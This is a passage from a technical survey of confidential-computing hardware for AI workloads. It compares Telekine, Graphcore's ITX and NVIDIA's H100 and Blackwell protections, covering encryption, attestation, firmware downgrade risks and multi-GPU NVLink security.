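With Telekine, training three image networks over a simulated connection with a 10-millisecond round trip took 10 to 22% longer than with a local GPU. Classifying one image with ResNet50 took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, but the overhead fell to 21% for batches of 256 images. Telekine was therefore practical for training and large batches but a poor choice for a service that had to answer one user quickly. It also did not hide a job's total running time, and an observer could tell different kinds of workload apart because they used different schedules.

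### Graphcore's ITX: a boundary without the host CPU

Two of Graviton's three designers, Kapil Vaswani and Stavros Volos of Microsoft Research, later worked with the chip company Graphcore on IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) for its Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). Vaswani and colleagues built ITX into the GC200, a chip with 1,472 small cores that each had their own memory, about 900 MB in total.

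Two features of the IPU made it easier to protect than a GPU. The cores' memory was all on the chip, so data moving between them didn't need encryption. Graphcore's compiler also fixed the full sequence of calculations and data transfers in the program before it ran, so the host only had to supply encrypted data when the program needed it. On a GPU, the driver and libraries keep issuing commands while a job runs, so the customer has to trust them to some extent.

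ITX had three hardware parts:

- A separate microcontroller on the circuit board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), held the device's identity and managed protected jobs.
- A trusted mode closed the IPU's memory and configuration registers to the host. The only way out of this mode was a reset that also erased the memory and keys.
- Four encryption engines sat between the PCIe connection and the cores. Each handled 16 GB/s, and together they kept up with the link in both directions.

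The additions to the IPU took up less than 1% of the chip and did not change its cores or memory.

#### Keys

The design derived all of a device's keys from one secret, which the CCU generated when it first started in the factory. Not even Graphcore could read this secret. At each start, a small permanent program combined it with a fingerprint of the next layer of firmware to derive further keys. That layer then derived the key for signing attestation reports, and this key also depended on a fingerprint of the firmware loaded after that layer.

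Altered firmware therefore received different keys and could not use the original's. A separate identity key stayed the same across updates so that Graphcore would not have to recertify every card. But a malicious second layer could use this key to attest to firmware that was not running. The CCU guarded against this by accepting only firmware that Graphcore had signed.

#### Running a job

In the mode that the team built and tested, several organizations could train a model together without trusting the server or one another:

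1. The model's developer compiled the training program on a trusted machine. The compiler also produced a manifest, which listed the fingerprint of the program and the points at which the IPU would need each key. The developer encrypted the program and initial weights, the data providers encrypted their data with keys of their own, and everyone uploaded the results to the server.

2. The host asked the CCU to start a job. The CCU stopped all traffic to the IPU, switched it into trusted mode, erased its memory and measured its configuration registers.

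3. The CCU signed a report containing those measurements, the manifest's fingerprint, the identities of the participants and a fresh public key. Each participant checked the report, used the public key to agree on a shared secret with the CCU, and sent its data keys encrypted under that secret. The participants could then go offline.

4. The CCU put the program's key into the encryption engines and a small loader onto every core. The loaders fetched the program from the host's memory in blocks of up to 1 KB. The engines decrypted each block and checked that nobody had altered it.

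5. Each block carried a number that depended on its place in the program or data. The core compared it with the number it expected, so the host could not repeat old blocks or change their order. The number and authentication code together took 32 bytes, about 3% of a full block.

6. Training began, and the CCU changed the keys at the points listed in the manifest. The host had to request each change. If it asked for the wrong key or asked at the wrong time, decryption failed and the job stopped.

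7. The IPU encrypted the finished model with a key available only to the recipients named in the report. The CCU then erased the memory, disabled the keys and reset the chip.

The host relayed messages but never had a key. This arrangement also worked with CPUs that had no TEE. Customers still had to trust the compiler, which they could run themselves, and the training script, which they could all read.

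#### Results and remaining gaps

Vaswani and colleagues trained three sizes of image network on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The overhead of protection was 3% for the largest network, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, and 58% for the smallest. The paper's abstract gives only the favorable case, an overhead of less than 5%.

Nearly all of the extra time was spent loading keys into the encryption engines, with only 1.3% spent encrypting data. The team blamed unoptimized prototype firmware. This explanation is plausible, since a delay caused mainly by key setup matters less in longer jobs. Even at a reduced clock speed, the protected IPU trained the networks 13 to 17 times as fast as 48 cores of an AMD server processor running under SEV-SNP.

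The test used a single IPU, and ITX did not encrypt the links between IPUs. This was a serious limitation for language models, because a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would have needed at least 78 IPUs to hold its weights in on-chip memory. The connection between the CCU and the IPU was also exposed, and an attacker who tapped it could retrieve the keys. The designers proposed moving the CCU onto the IPU chip and adding encryption engines for the links between IPUs in a later generation.

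The software was also incomplete. The loader did not yet check the fingerprint of the whole program, and a job could not securely resume after an interruption. Inference was left for future work. Any preparation of users' data on the server would have required a CPU TEE, which would have given up part of ITX's advantage.

ITX was not yet a commercial product in 2022. The GC200 chip contained the encryption engines and trusted mode, but the CCU was on a development board that Graphcore did not sell. According to the paper, Graphcore would perform factory certification if it adopted ITX in its products, and significant work remained before production.

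### Comparing the boundaries

| Design | What the customer had to trust | Hardware it required | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton, 2018 | GPU package and firmware; CPU enclave | Changes to the GPU's command processor and PCIe controller | Timing; links between GPUs |
| HIX, 2019 | CPU; driver in an enclave; GPU card | Changes to CPU instructions, address translation and the PCIe root complex | Physical attacks on PCIe and GPU memory; timing |
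| HETEE, 2020 | Security controller and sealed chassis | Controller, PCIe switches and enclosure; ordinary accelerators | Unencrypted internal traffic if someone opened the chassis |
| Telekine, 2020 | Customer's own computer; protected GPU | A GPU like Graviton's, with further changes | Total running time; type of workload |
| ITX, 2022 | IPU and CCU; compiler | Encryption engines, trusted mode and CCU | Links between IPUs and to the CCU; power use and timing |
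| Honeycomb, 2023 | CPU TEE; validator and monitors; GPU firmware | A trusted path to an ordinary GPU | Timing; physical attacks if that path was not secure |

The reported overheads cannot be used to rank these designs. Graviton's and HIX's overheads depended on software encryption and old GPUs, Telekine's training figures included a network delay that its baseline did not have, and ITX's overhead varied almost twentyfold with the size of the neural network. Across the designs, programs that did a lot of arithmetic on little data slowed down the least.

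NVIDIA announced the H100's protections while the ITX team was finishing its paper, and Vaswani and colleagues found that the two designs had the same core principles. Like Graviton, both relied on a hardware root of trust for attestation and trusted the memory inside the package. NVIDIA also isolated the whole GPU, as ITX did with the IPU. This was simpler than Graviton's page-by-page ownership.

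Unlike ITX and Graviton, the H100 relied on the driver to verify the GPU and set up the encrypted channel, so the driver had to run inside a CVM, along with a full operating system. In this respect the H100 was closer to HIX. Its customers had to trust much more software than ITX would have required, but they could keep using NVIDIA's existing driver and programming tools. NVIDIA did not adopt Telekine's fixed schedule, HETEE's sealed chassis or Honeycomb's validation of programs.

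## How NVIDIA's H100 isolates data, encrypts traffic and proves its state

### From film playback to Ampere Protected Memory

NVIDIA's protected GPU began with copy protection for films. Studios don't want viewers to copy a film after the GPU has decrypted it, so NVIDIA's GPUs can hold the decrypted frames in an area of memory called a "video protected region". Any engine (a specialized unit on the chip) that reads from this region causes a fault if it then tries to write outside it. The only exception is a secured display engine, which sends the frames to the screen.

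When confidential computing appeared on CPUs, a few NVIDIA engineers wondered whether a GPU could also keep a customer's data from a cloud operator. NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, the generation before the H100's Hopper, already had most of the necessary parts. With new firmware, an Ampere GPU could hold a customer's data in a protected region of memory and let only a security microcontroller called SEC2 carry data out, after encrypting it. Any other engine that tried would cause a fault. NVIDIA named this Ampere Protected Memory (APM).

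According to Microsoft, which worked on APM with NVIDIA, the GPU driver checked a signed report from the GPU and agreed on a session key with SEC2. The driver then encrypted the data and placed it in memory that the GPU could reach. SEC2 fetched the data, decrypted it and put it in the protected region.

APM kept data confidential but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. A host could tamper with the customer's program and make the GPU produce wrong answers, but the data stayed confidential because the altered program still could not write it outside the protected region.

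Microsoft offered APM on Azure in a private preview, with up to four A100 GPUs per virtual machine. The preview's CPU-side protection was also incomplete. The conference talk *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) shows that the preview used Azure's "Trusted Launch" virtual machines instead of CVMs. Trusted Launch records which software a virtual machine started with but does not encrypt the machine's memory.

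Full protection needed new circuits, which the engineers requested late in the H100's hardware development. That may be one reason the design uses existing parts of the GPU for so many security tasks, although NVIDIA would also have had reason to do this to keep old software working.

### Access control inside the GPU

In CC mode, the H100 keeps data in plaintext inside the GPU and relies on the hardware to block unauthorized access. It encrypts data that travels outside the GPU, because the host can read the wires and memory the data crosses. Leaving the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted lets programs run at full memory speed but makes the data more vulnerable to physical attack.

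Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region (CPR), which holds the model's weights, the prompts and the programs. The host can still read and write the small part outside the CPR. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU uses that part for encrypted commands and for encrypted data moving between GPUs.

One firewall blocks access to the CPR over PCIe, and another blocks access by other GPUs over NVLink. The PCIe firewall also applies to the customer's own CVM, so even the driver inside the CVM has to use the encrypted route.

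The PCIe firewall also has to cover the GPU's control registers, which the CPU reaches through a range of addresses called BAR0. NVIDIA could not block the whole range because the host needs some registers to manage the card. A new circuit, the BAR0 decoupler, gives the host a limited view of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by reading the entire 16 MB range 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode off, about 333,000 reads returned a value other than zero. With CC mode on, only 1,042 did, so an attacker cannot easily tell a hidden register from an address with no register behind it. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields contain, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why the host needs them.

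The firewalls block access by outsiders, and the rule from film playback stops the GPU's own engines from writing data out. The compute engines, which run the customer's programs, can use only the CPR, and the GPU raises a fault if a program tries to reach other memory. Customers' programs can move data across the boundary only through the DMA engines, also called copy engines, whose circuits encrypt all data leaving the CPR and decrypt and check all data entering it.

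NVIDIA also restricted several less direct ways into the GPU. CC mode disables both the performance counters that attackers had exploited on earlier GPUs and JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips. Servers usually have a small management processor that gives technicians remote access to every component. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the H100 gives this processor only basic information about the card's health.

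#### Erasing memory between customers

The host controls whether a GPU runs in CC mode. It writes the setting to a small permanent memory on the card and resets the GPU. The mode cannot change without a reset, and every reset erases the GPU's memory, registers and encryption keys. A host can therefore turn the protection off, but the customer's data on the GPU is erased before the host can read it.

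During a reset, a lock first blocks all access to GPU memory. The firmware then erases the memory, sets up the firewalls and only then turns on the PCIe connection. Nertney notes that the lock also defeats cold boot attacks. When a customer's CVM shuts down, the GPU stays locked until the next reset.

The driver also has the GPU erase memory during a session, whenever the customer's software frees it. Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs these commands so that the host cannot alter them, and that SEC2 checks the signature before overwriting the memory with zeros.

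### Session keys and AES-GCM

When the NVIDIA driver loads inside the CVM, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol that lets a device prove its identity and agree on encryption keys. The driver and GPU establish a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. The host carries these messages but cannot calculate the secret from them.

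A host could still try to intercept the session by performing one exchange with the CVM and another with the GPU. Attestation prevents this by proving to the driver that the other end of the session is a real GPU.

Both sides then derive a set of working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
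| GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip | Management commands, small transfers and error reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Commands that set up work queues or erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data and programs | 32 |

Each copy engine has four keys because it uses two for each direction, one for ordinary programs and one for the operating system's kernel. All the keys disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

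The copy engines use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM encrypts a message and produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and every bit of the message. If the host changes the message in transit, the receiver calculates a different tag and rejects the message.

Each message also uses a new number from a counter, so sending the same prompt twice produces two different ciphertexts. The counter also prevents replays, because the receiver uses its own count and ignores any number the sender might supply. Suppose the host records message 7 and sends it again after message 8. The GPU tries to decrypt it as message 9, finds that the tag is wrong and rejects it. The counter has 96 bits, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the numbers run out.

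### One prompt, from the CVM to the GPU and back

Suppose a CVM has already loaded a language model onto an H100 in CC mode, and a user's prompt arrives.

1. The prompt's tokens start in the CVM's private memory. The CPU's hardware holds the key to that memory, and no software can read the key, not even software in the CVM.

2. The program that serves the model asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing, to copy the tokens to the GPU. NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM encrypts them with a session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. Only the CVM and one of the GPU's copy engines hold this key.

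3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. The hypervisor, or somebody with a probe on the connection, can see how long the message is and when it passes, but has no key to open it.

4. The copy engine checks the authentication tag, decrypts the tokens and writes them into the CPR. No key protects them from this point, because they are in plaintext. The firewalls do that job instead.

5. The driver sends the command to run the model, also in encrypted form. The compute engines read the tokens and weights and write their intermediate results, all in plaintext within the CPR.

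6. A copy engine encrypts the answer with a second session key, reserved for traffic toward the CPU, and writes it to a bounce buffer. The CVM and the copy engine hold this key too.

7. The driver checks and decrypts the answer into the CVM's private memory, where the CPU's memory key protects it again. The CVM then encrypts it for the network with a key that it shares with the user.

The model's weights went through the first four steps before the service opened.

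Gu and colleagues could not confirm every detail of this path because the part of the driver that handles CUDA transfers is closed source. They saw this code collect the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions. They guessed the rest from how CUDA normally moves data and which data would need protection.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, has a second option that avoids bounce buffers. It uses TDISP, a standard for admitting a PCIe device into a CVM's trust boundary, so that the GPU can read the CVM's private memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe this as a future alternative that also needs a compatible CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers for both generations.

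#### Getting commands past the firewall

Sending commands securely is harder than sending data. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes commands into a queue that both the CPU and the GPU can access. In CC mode, the queue has to be inside the CPR so that the host cannot change it, but then the driver cannot write to it either. The driver can leave encrypted commands in shared memory, but the GPU would first need a command to fetch and decrypt them.

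Gu and colleagues traced how one of NVIDIA's open-source drivers gets around this. The driver first sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands, which it signs but does not encrypt because they contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 work queues inside the CPR. Each queue then repeatedly decrypts the next command and runs it. From then on, the driver only has to put encrypted commands in shared memory.

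#### Information that still travels in plaintext

Nertney states that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues found exceptions when they examined an H100 with versions 550 and 570 of the driver. In the queue that carries management commands to the GSP, the commands were encrypted, but their headers and the markers showing which command to read or write next were not. The host could see when commands passed and sometimes guess their type from their length. It might also be able to move the markers so that the GPU skipped or repeated a command.

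SEC2 had a related problem because on the H100 it can decrypt messages and check signatures but cannot encrypt. The signals it sends when it finishes a task, including erasing memory, therefore travel in plaintext, and the host could tamper with them. None of these gaps exposed a prompt or a model's weights, but they mean that some traffic is not encrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute them to older parts of the driver, which NVIDIA has had to adapt one by one.

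### What changes for CUDA programs

Most CUDA programs run in CC mode without changes, because the driver and firmware take care of the encryption. The main exceptions are functions that let the GPU read a program's memory directly:

| CUDA function | Ordinary mode | CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| `cudaMallocManaged()` | The driver moves data between CPU and GPU memory as the program needs it | The same, but the driver encrypts the data and sends it through a bounce buffer |
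| `cudaHostAlloc()` and `cudaMallocHost()` | They reserve CPU memory that the GPU can read directly | The driver treats this memory as if `cudaMallocManaged()` had reserved it, which makes access slower |
| `cudaHostRegister()` | It opens memory that the program already uses to the GPU | It returns an error |

The last function cannot work with bounce buffers, because it would give the GPU direct access to the CVM's private memory. Few of NVIDIA's own libraries used it, and in 2023 the company was rewriting those that did.

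Administrators also have to run `nvidia-persistenced`, a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. By default, the driver shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In CC mode, this would destroy the session keys, and the GPU cannot start a new session until a reset has erased its memory. A model's weights would therefore be lost whenever the service was idle.

### How the GPU proves its state

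To let each H100 prove its state, NVIDIA burns a private key into it at the factory. According to Nertney, NVIDIA then destroys every other copy of the key, keeps only the public half and issues a certificate for it. At each full reset, the GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key, as in Graphcore's ITX. The permanent key certifies the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports.

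The GPU also runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and each stage of its start-up checks the next. Attestation shows the customer which signed firmware is running and how the host has configured the GPU, which the start-up checks do not.

#### What the GPU measures

An attestation report has room for 64 measurements, each a cryptographic fingerprint of some part of the GPU's state. NVIDIA could not have the GPU measure everything. There are too many registers and too much memory, and nobody could predict what all the values should be. The firmware instead measures selected items. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the main kinds:

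- fuses that control debugging and confidential computing
- firmware stored on the card, and firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU
- the state of the PCIe firewall and debugging connections
- settings that distinguish production use from development

A verifier compares the measurements with expected values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Each version of the card's start-up firmware and each version of the driver package has its own manifest, because NVIDIA releases the two separately.

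#### How a verifier checks the report

The program that checks the report is called a verifier. It works as follows:

1. The verifier generates a random number, which the GPU must include in its report, as in CPU attestation.

2. The GPU returns the signed report. A chain of five certificates connects its attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies a copy of the root, but the verifier uses its own copy instead, since a compromised driver could supply a fake one.

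3. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then checks the report's signature and the random number.

4. It reads the firmware and driver versions in the report, downloads the matching manifests, and checks their signatures and whether NVIDIA has revoked them.

5. It compares the measurements with the values in the manifests. If one differs, the GPU fails.

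6. If everything matches, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. CUDA programs cannot use the GPU before then.

A customer can run the verifier inside the CVM or use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS performs the comparison on NVIDIA's servers and returns a signed result called a token. The customer's other systems can check the token's signature without having to evaluate GPU measurements.

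The local verifier is open source, but it relies on NVIDIA's online services for manifests and revocation data (*Attestation using Local Verifier*). For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA sells access to Trust Outpost, which stores copies of this data on the customer's premises (*Customer-Managed Attestation*). These copies can go out of date, so a site might accept a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

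### Releasing the model's key

A valid GPU report does not show that the CVM is safe. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described modifying the NVIDIA driver inside a virtual machine and expecting attestation to fail, but it passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

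This is a serious gap if a customer checks only the GPU. The driver holds the session keys and handles every prompt in plaintext, so a malicious driver could send everything to the operator while the GPU's attestation showed no problem. The CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. Depending on how the CVM starts, this may require an extra mechanism to check files on its disk, as the developer pointed out.

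The CPU's report shows that the CVM is running the right driver and the right verification software, but not what state the GPU is in. The verification software then checks the GPU. Intel, whose Trust Authority service can check both reports, also says that the GPU's protected environment depends on the CPU's to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data passing between them.

Azure's design combines the two reports. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that a program in the CVM can add the GPU's measurements to a virtual security chip, which keeps a running record of what the machine has loaded. AMD's security processor attests to the virtual chip, so a remote customer can check the CPU and the GPU through one chain of evidence.

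The owner of a model can use these reports to decide when to release the model's decryption key. The owner uploads the encrypted weights and leaves the key with a broker, a program that runs somewhere the owner trusts. NVIDIA documents this arrangement with a broker called Trustee, which can use NRAS to check the GPU. The CVM sends its evidence to the broker, which releases the key only if the evidence satisfies the owner's rules. The CVM then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through the bounce buffer.

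If either report fails, the broker should keep the key, so the operator has only an encrypted file. But the hardware does not require the owner to ask for both reports. If the owner's rules cover only the GPU, the broker would release the key to a CVM like the one with the modified driver.

### A genuine GPU with old firmware

A host could attack a customer by providing a real H100 that runs an old version of NVIDIA's firmware with a known security flaw. Microsoft lists this among the attacks that a confidential GPU must withstand.

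Most of the checks do not detect old firmware. The GPU is genuine, NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the report's signature is valid. The measurements also match, because the verifier compares them with the manifest for the firmware version that the GPU reports.

Two other checks can catch it. NVIDIA can revoke the old version's manifest, which makes verification fail. The customer can also set a minimum version, since the verification result includes the firmware and driver version numbers, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. A careful customer would use both checks, because revocation depends on NVIDIA knowing about the flaw and acting on it.

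NVIDIA can also put a manifest's certificate "on hold" instead of revoking it. The local verifier has an option to continue despite a hold, and the verification result then includes a warning. This option gives customers time to update thousands of GPUs without stopping their services, but a customer who checks only whether verification passed could miss the warning.

NVIDIA also limits a host's ability to go back to old firmware. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper systems from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This limit does not apply to GPUs that have not yet received version 1.8.0.

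Strict checks can also reject safe GPUs. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so a repaired GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch error. NVIDIA advises updating the driver, which is better than teaching administrators to ignore the error, because tampering could produce the same kind of mismatch.

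### A GPU in developer mode

Besides CC mode on and off, the H100 has a third setting for developers, called CC-DevTools. NVIDIA added it because CC mode disables the performance counters. In CC-DevTools, the driver follows the same steps as in CC mode, but the counters work.

NVIDIA's descriptions of this mode conflict. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, as well as a technical article by NVIDIA, describe the protections as off. Nertney describes it as full CC mode except for the data paths that the developer tools need, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption remains active. Customers should treat the mode as unprotected, since the performance counters are open to attackers even under the most favorable description.

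A dishonest host could put a GPU into this mode, and the customer's programs would still run normally. But a customer who checks the GPU's attestation report will detect this, because the report records which of the three modes the GPU is in, and the host cannot edit it without breaking the signature. To change the mode after the customer has checked, the host would have to reset the GPU, which erases the customer's data.

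### A customer who does not trust NVIDIA

NVIDIA designs the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and writes the driver. It also publishes the reference measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. If the customer uses NRAS, NVIDIA evaluates the attestation evidence as well. Customers who distrust the cloud operator can rely on NVIDIA instead, but they have few alternatives if they also distrust NVIDIA.

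Using another company's verifier can still mean relying on NVIDIA's judgment of the GPU. Intel's Trust Authority normally sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS and copies NVIDIA's findings into its own signed result. Intel also offers a local version, but that uses NVIDIA's verifier.

A customer who runs the open-source verifier locally can see each mismatched measurement and decide whether to accept the GPU. Nertney explains that NRAS instead has a policy step that can accept a GPU despite mismatches if NVIDIA knows the reason. That is sensible for cases like repaired memory, but a customer who sees only the final result is relying on NVIDIA's judgment.

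NVIDIA prefers NRAS, as the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows, and discourages customers from running the local verifier by itself in production. This recommendation suits customers who mainly worry about the cloud operator, because NRAS runs outside the operator's machines, but it is less suitable for those who worry about NVIDIA.

The local verifier still compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The developer in the forum thread asked whether outsiders could reproduce those values, and the reply did not offer a way. A match therefore shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released, but not that the release is free of mistakes or backdoors. Most of the firmware is also closed source.

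None of this gives NVIDIA routine access to customers' data. NRAS receives measurements and certificates, not prompts or weights. To spy on a customer, NVIDIA would probably have to sign malicious firmware and get it onto the right machine, most likely with the operator's help. A customer who accepts only a few firmware versions and records their measurements might notice a version made for one target. But this defense fails if the backdoor is in a version that everyone uses, or in the chip itself. For a customer who considers that a realistic threat, the H100's attestation is not enough, whichever verifier they use.

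## Protecting many GPUs and the links between them

The largest models need several GPUs, but NVIDIA built the H100's protections around a single one. The first general release, in February 2024, covered only one H100 assigned to one CVM (NVIDIA, 2024). NVIDIA has since extended protection to eight GPUs in a server and has announced it for racks of 72.

### What GPUs send one another

Tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, divides the weights of each layer among the GPUs. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the products to get 23. One GPU holds the weight 4 and computes 8, while another holds the weight 5 and computes 15. To get the layer's output, they must exchange these numbers and add them, which is called an all-reduce. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes an all-reduce of the full set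 of activations at every layer, each time the model runs.

Other ways of splitting a model need less traffic. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so activations move between GPUs only at the boundaries between blocks. Expert parallelism, used for models with many specialized subnetworks, sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold the subnetworks that token uses. In every case, the traffic is derived from users' prompts.

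During inference, the weights mostly stay on the GPUs that loaded them, so an eavesdropper on the links would learn about prompts and answers first. But much of a layer's arithmetic is linear, so an eavesdropper who recorded enough of its inputs and outputs could begin to solve for the weights. During training, the GPUs also exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that they calculate from the training data.

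CC mode on Hopper avoided this exposure by not letting GPUs work together. NVIDIA's August 2025 release still allowed only one GPU per CVM in this mode, a limit the company described as temporary (NVIDIA, 2025). The release did let one server host several CVMs with one GPU each, which helps a provider rent out single GPUs but doesn't help a customer whose model needs eight.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

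For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA introduced a separate mode called Protected PCIe. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one CVM, along with the four NVSwitch chips that route NVLink traffic. Data still travels between the CVM and each GPU through encrypted bounce buffers, but it travels between GPUs in plaintext. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance, although the 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud had described encrypted transfers between H100s.

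The customer therefore has to trust the NVLink wiring and switches inside the server. Giving all of them to one CVM keeps other customers off the links. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, because a switch with altered firmware could copy everything passing through it. The customer's data still reaches the host's software only as ciphertext.

The mode offers much less protection against someone with physical access. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. The reply confirmed it and gave three reasons why the attack would be difficult:

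- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker might have trouble finding an analyzer that can decode it.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyzer.
- The attachment might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the customer could notice.

The reply called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security." The tradeoff seems reasonable for a customer worried about a hacked hypervisor or a technician with brief, unsupervised access to the servers. It is a poor one for a customer who distrusts the provider, because a provider could practice attacks on its own servers for as long as it liked. A customer who noticed a slow GPU would also be more likely to suspect a software problem than a probe.

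Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four switches, so a customer who needs four protected GPUs has to take all eight. It also requires programs to use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and prevents separate programs from sharing GPU memory through CUDA.

The software also doesn't replace the session keys between the CPU and GPUs while the CVM is running, although it does in Hopper's CC mode. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break it. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the CVM and start it again. A service that runs for months would need planned interruptions long enough to reload the weights.

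### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell's NVLink connections have their own encryption circuits, which run at close to the full speed of the link, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A probe between two GPUs picks up only ciphertext, so customers no longer have to trust the wiring to keep data secret, though they still have to trust the GPUs and their firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain whether the switches decrypt traffic, so it is unclear how much customers must trust them.

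Some functions remain unavailable, including multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and an NVSwitch copies it to several other GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found multicast blocked on protected B200s, so software that depended on it had to use a slower or more roundabout method. Encryption cannot be the whole reason, because Protected PCIe also blocks multicast and doesn't encrypt NVLink. It may contribute, though, since a switch cannot simply copy one encrypted message to GPUs that have different keys.

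The feature reached customers later than NVIDIA's documents suggested. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed an eight-GPU Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink among those NVIDIA "currently supports." But according to the release notes from the same month, each CVM could use only one B200. A user in the forum thread who gave a CVM eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear, and was told in a reply that the feature would come in an upcoming release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

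In June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured training and inference on eight protected B200s. The following month, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and its successor, the B300. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight can hold about 1.46 trillion one-byte parameters, before allowing for key-value caches. One protected server is therefore enough for most models, but not for the multi-trillion-parameter ones that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described.

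### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA announced a larger protected system, Vera Rubin NVL72, at the CES trade show in January 2026. The rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus, including the NVLink connections, and called it the first platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and NVLink at this scale. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as a single security domain.

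A customer using a Vera Rubin rack would depend on NVIDIA more than before. In Hopper and eight-GPU Blackwell servers, an Intel or AMD processor protects the CVM and attests to the GPU driver inside it. NVIDIA also makes the CPU in a Vera Rubin rack, so NVIDIA hardware would attest to both the company's driver and its GPUs.

These racks became generally available on Oracle's cloud on October 27, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud*. But the B200's history shows that a rack can be on sale before its confidential-computing software is ready. NVIDIA's product page names Rubin as a supported platform and refers readers to a separate list for the exact configurations.

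That level of detail is harder to find for Rubin. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers (packaged applications that each run inside a small CVM) lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000. The *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 of the same software add the B300. Neither lists a Rubin system. Containers are only one way to use the hardware, so Rubin's protections may still be available, but a customer should get the supported configuration in writing before relying on them.

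The status of Grace Blackwell, the preceding generation of NVIDIA racks, is even less clear. These systems, the GB200 and GB300, combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs. Supermicro markets the 72-GPU GB300 rack with confidential computing in *Secure AI*. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that the small GB10 chip does not support confidential computing and asked whether the GB200 also lacked support. Someone replied that the restriction was specific to the GB10.

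That reply is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm that the GB200 works. *Supported Platforms* lists neither the GB200 nor the GB300. The CPU is another reason for doubt, because Nertney and Mandakolathur require one with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and Grace is an Arm processor that has neither. Supermicro's marketing is not enough evidence that a customer can run a CVM with protected GPUs on these racks.

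| System | GPUs protected together | NVLink traffic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, CC mode | 1 | Not available | Released |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext | Released |
| B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Released and independently measured |
| B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Listed as supported |
| GB200 and GB300 racks | Unclear | Unclear | Marketed by a server maker; absent from the container support list |
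| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 announced | Encryption announced | Named as supported; absent from the container support list |

#### When the customer runs the whole server

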